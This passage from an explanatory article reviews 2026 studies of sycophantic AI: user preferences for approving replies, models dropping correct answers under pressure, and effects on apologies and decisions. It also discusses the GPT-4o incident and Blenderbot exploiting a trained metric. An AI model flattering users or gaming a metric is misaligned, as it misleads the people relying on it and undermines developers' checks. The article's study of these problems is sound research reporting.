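Later experiments tested this directly, and the answer depends on what the flattering assistant is compared with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest preference. In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, people either imagined being in a conflict or discussed a real one from their own lives with an AI. The AI either approved or disapproved of what they had done. People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the AI again. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they show that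 people prefer approval to criticism, but not whether they prefer flattery to an ordinary reply.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

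Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary one with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. However, the roughly 400 human participants, who either discussed policy or got feedback on their emails, found the accuracy-first version less satisfying and less respectful than the other three. The ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly on either rating, but with about 50 people per version in each study, modest differences could have gone undetected.

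In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), extra flattery lowered users' ratings of an AI. The 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, some of them after talking to an AI. The ordinary AI was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's initial leaning. A version instructed to flatter more had a gap of 59 points, and users rated it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, but this result was only marginally significant.

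Together, the studies suggest that users penalise disagreement but don't reward ever more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann think existing models may already give users close to the amount of validation they like best. If so, training on ratings would mostly make a chatbot less willing to contradict people, and users who are wrong would be worse off.

### What flattering replies do to people

Cheng and colleagues found that after discussing a real conflict with an approving AI, people felt about 25% more strongly that they had been in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, which the researchers chose because most readers of an online forum had thought the person was in the wrong. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after approving ones.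 Nobody could check who was right in the real conflicts, so some people who felt vindicated may have been right.

Other decisions seem less vulnerable. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they were leaning before they talked to the AI, and compared their final choices with those of people who had no AI. The ordinary AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 experts had predicted that it would drive them apart. The more flattering version weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no AI. The researchers suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments in the replies.

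In Naveed and Fain's study, the version of the AI did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. Participants who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident in their views, which may be part of why they liked it less.

Flattery seems to do the most harm when people want to hear that they behaved well. A satisfaction score would not reveal this harm, because the people who got worse advice gave higher ratings.

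### Feedback as one signal among several

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had earlier led the work on ADEM, comments in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* that training on thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. One could go further and stop using feedback for evaluation too.

But without user feedback, developers would have to rely on substitutes such as trained metrics and LLM judges, which have their own failures. A chatbot can also learn to exploit a trained metric, as Blenderbot did, and LLM judges missed faults that MyScholarQA's users noticed at once. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped alert the company to the GPT-4o problem within two days of the full release. The participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment themselves gave lower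 ratings to the most flattering AI.

How heavily developers weight user feedback and how they check it matter more than whether they use it. In the invented example, thumbs ratings did no harm at a weight of 0.25. Developers can also measure something that approval cannot improve, such as whether the model sticks to correct answers under pressure. On that test, Naveed and Fain's ordinary and accuracy-first versions scored 22 points apart, and the worse one got the better ratings. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

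Developers could also ask users later, for example after a week, whether the advice had worked. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, and not just whether people liked an answer in the moment, but it did not describe the new measures. Cheng and colleagues recorded people's intentions right after the chat, so they could not tell whether anyone went on to apologise, or was glad to have done so.
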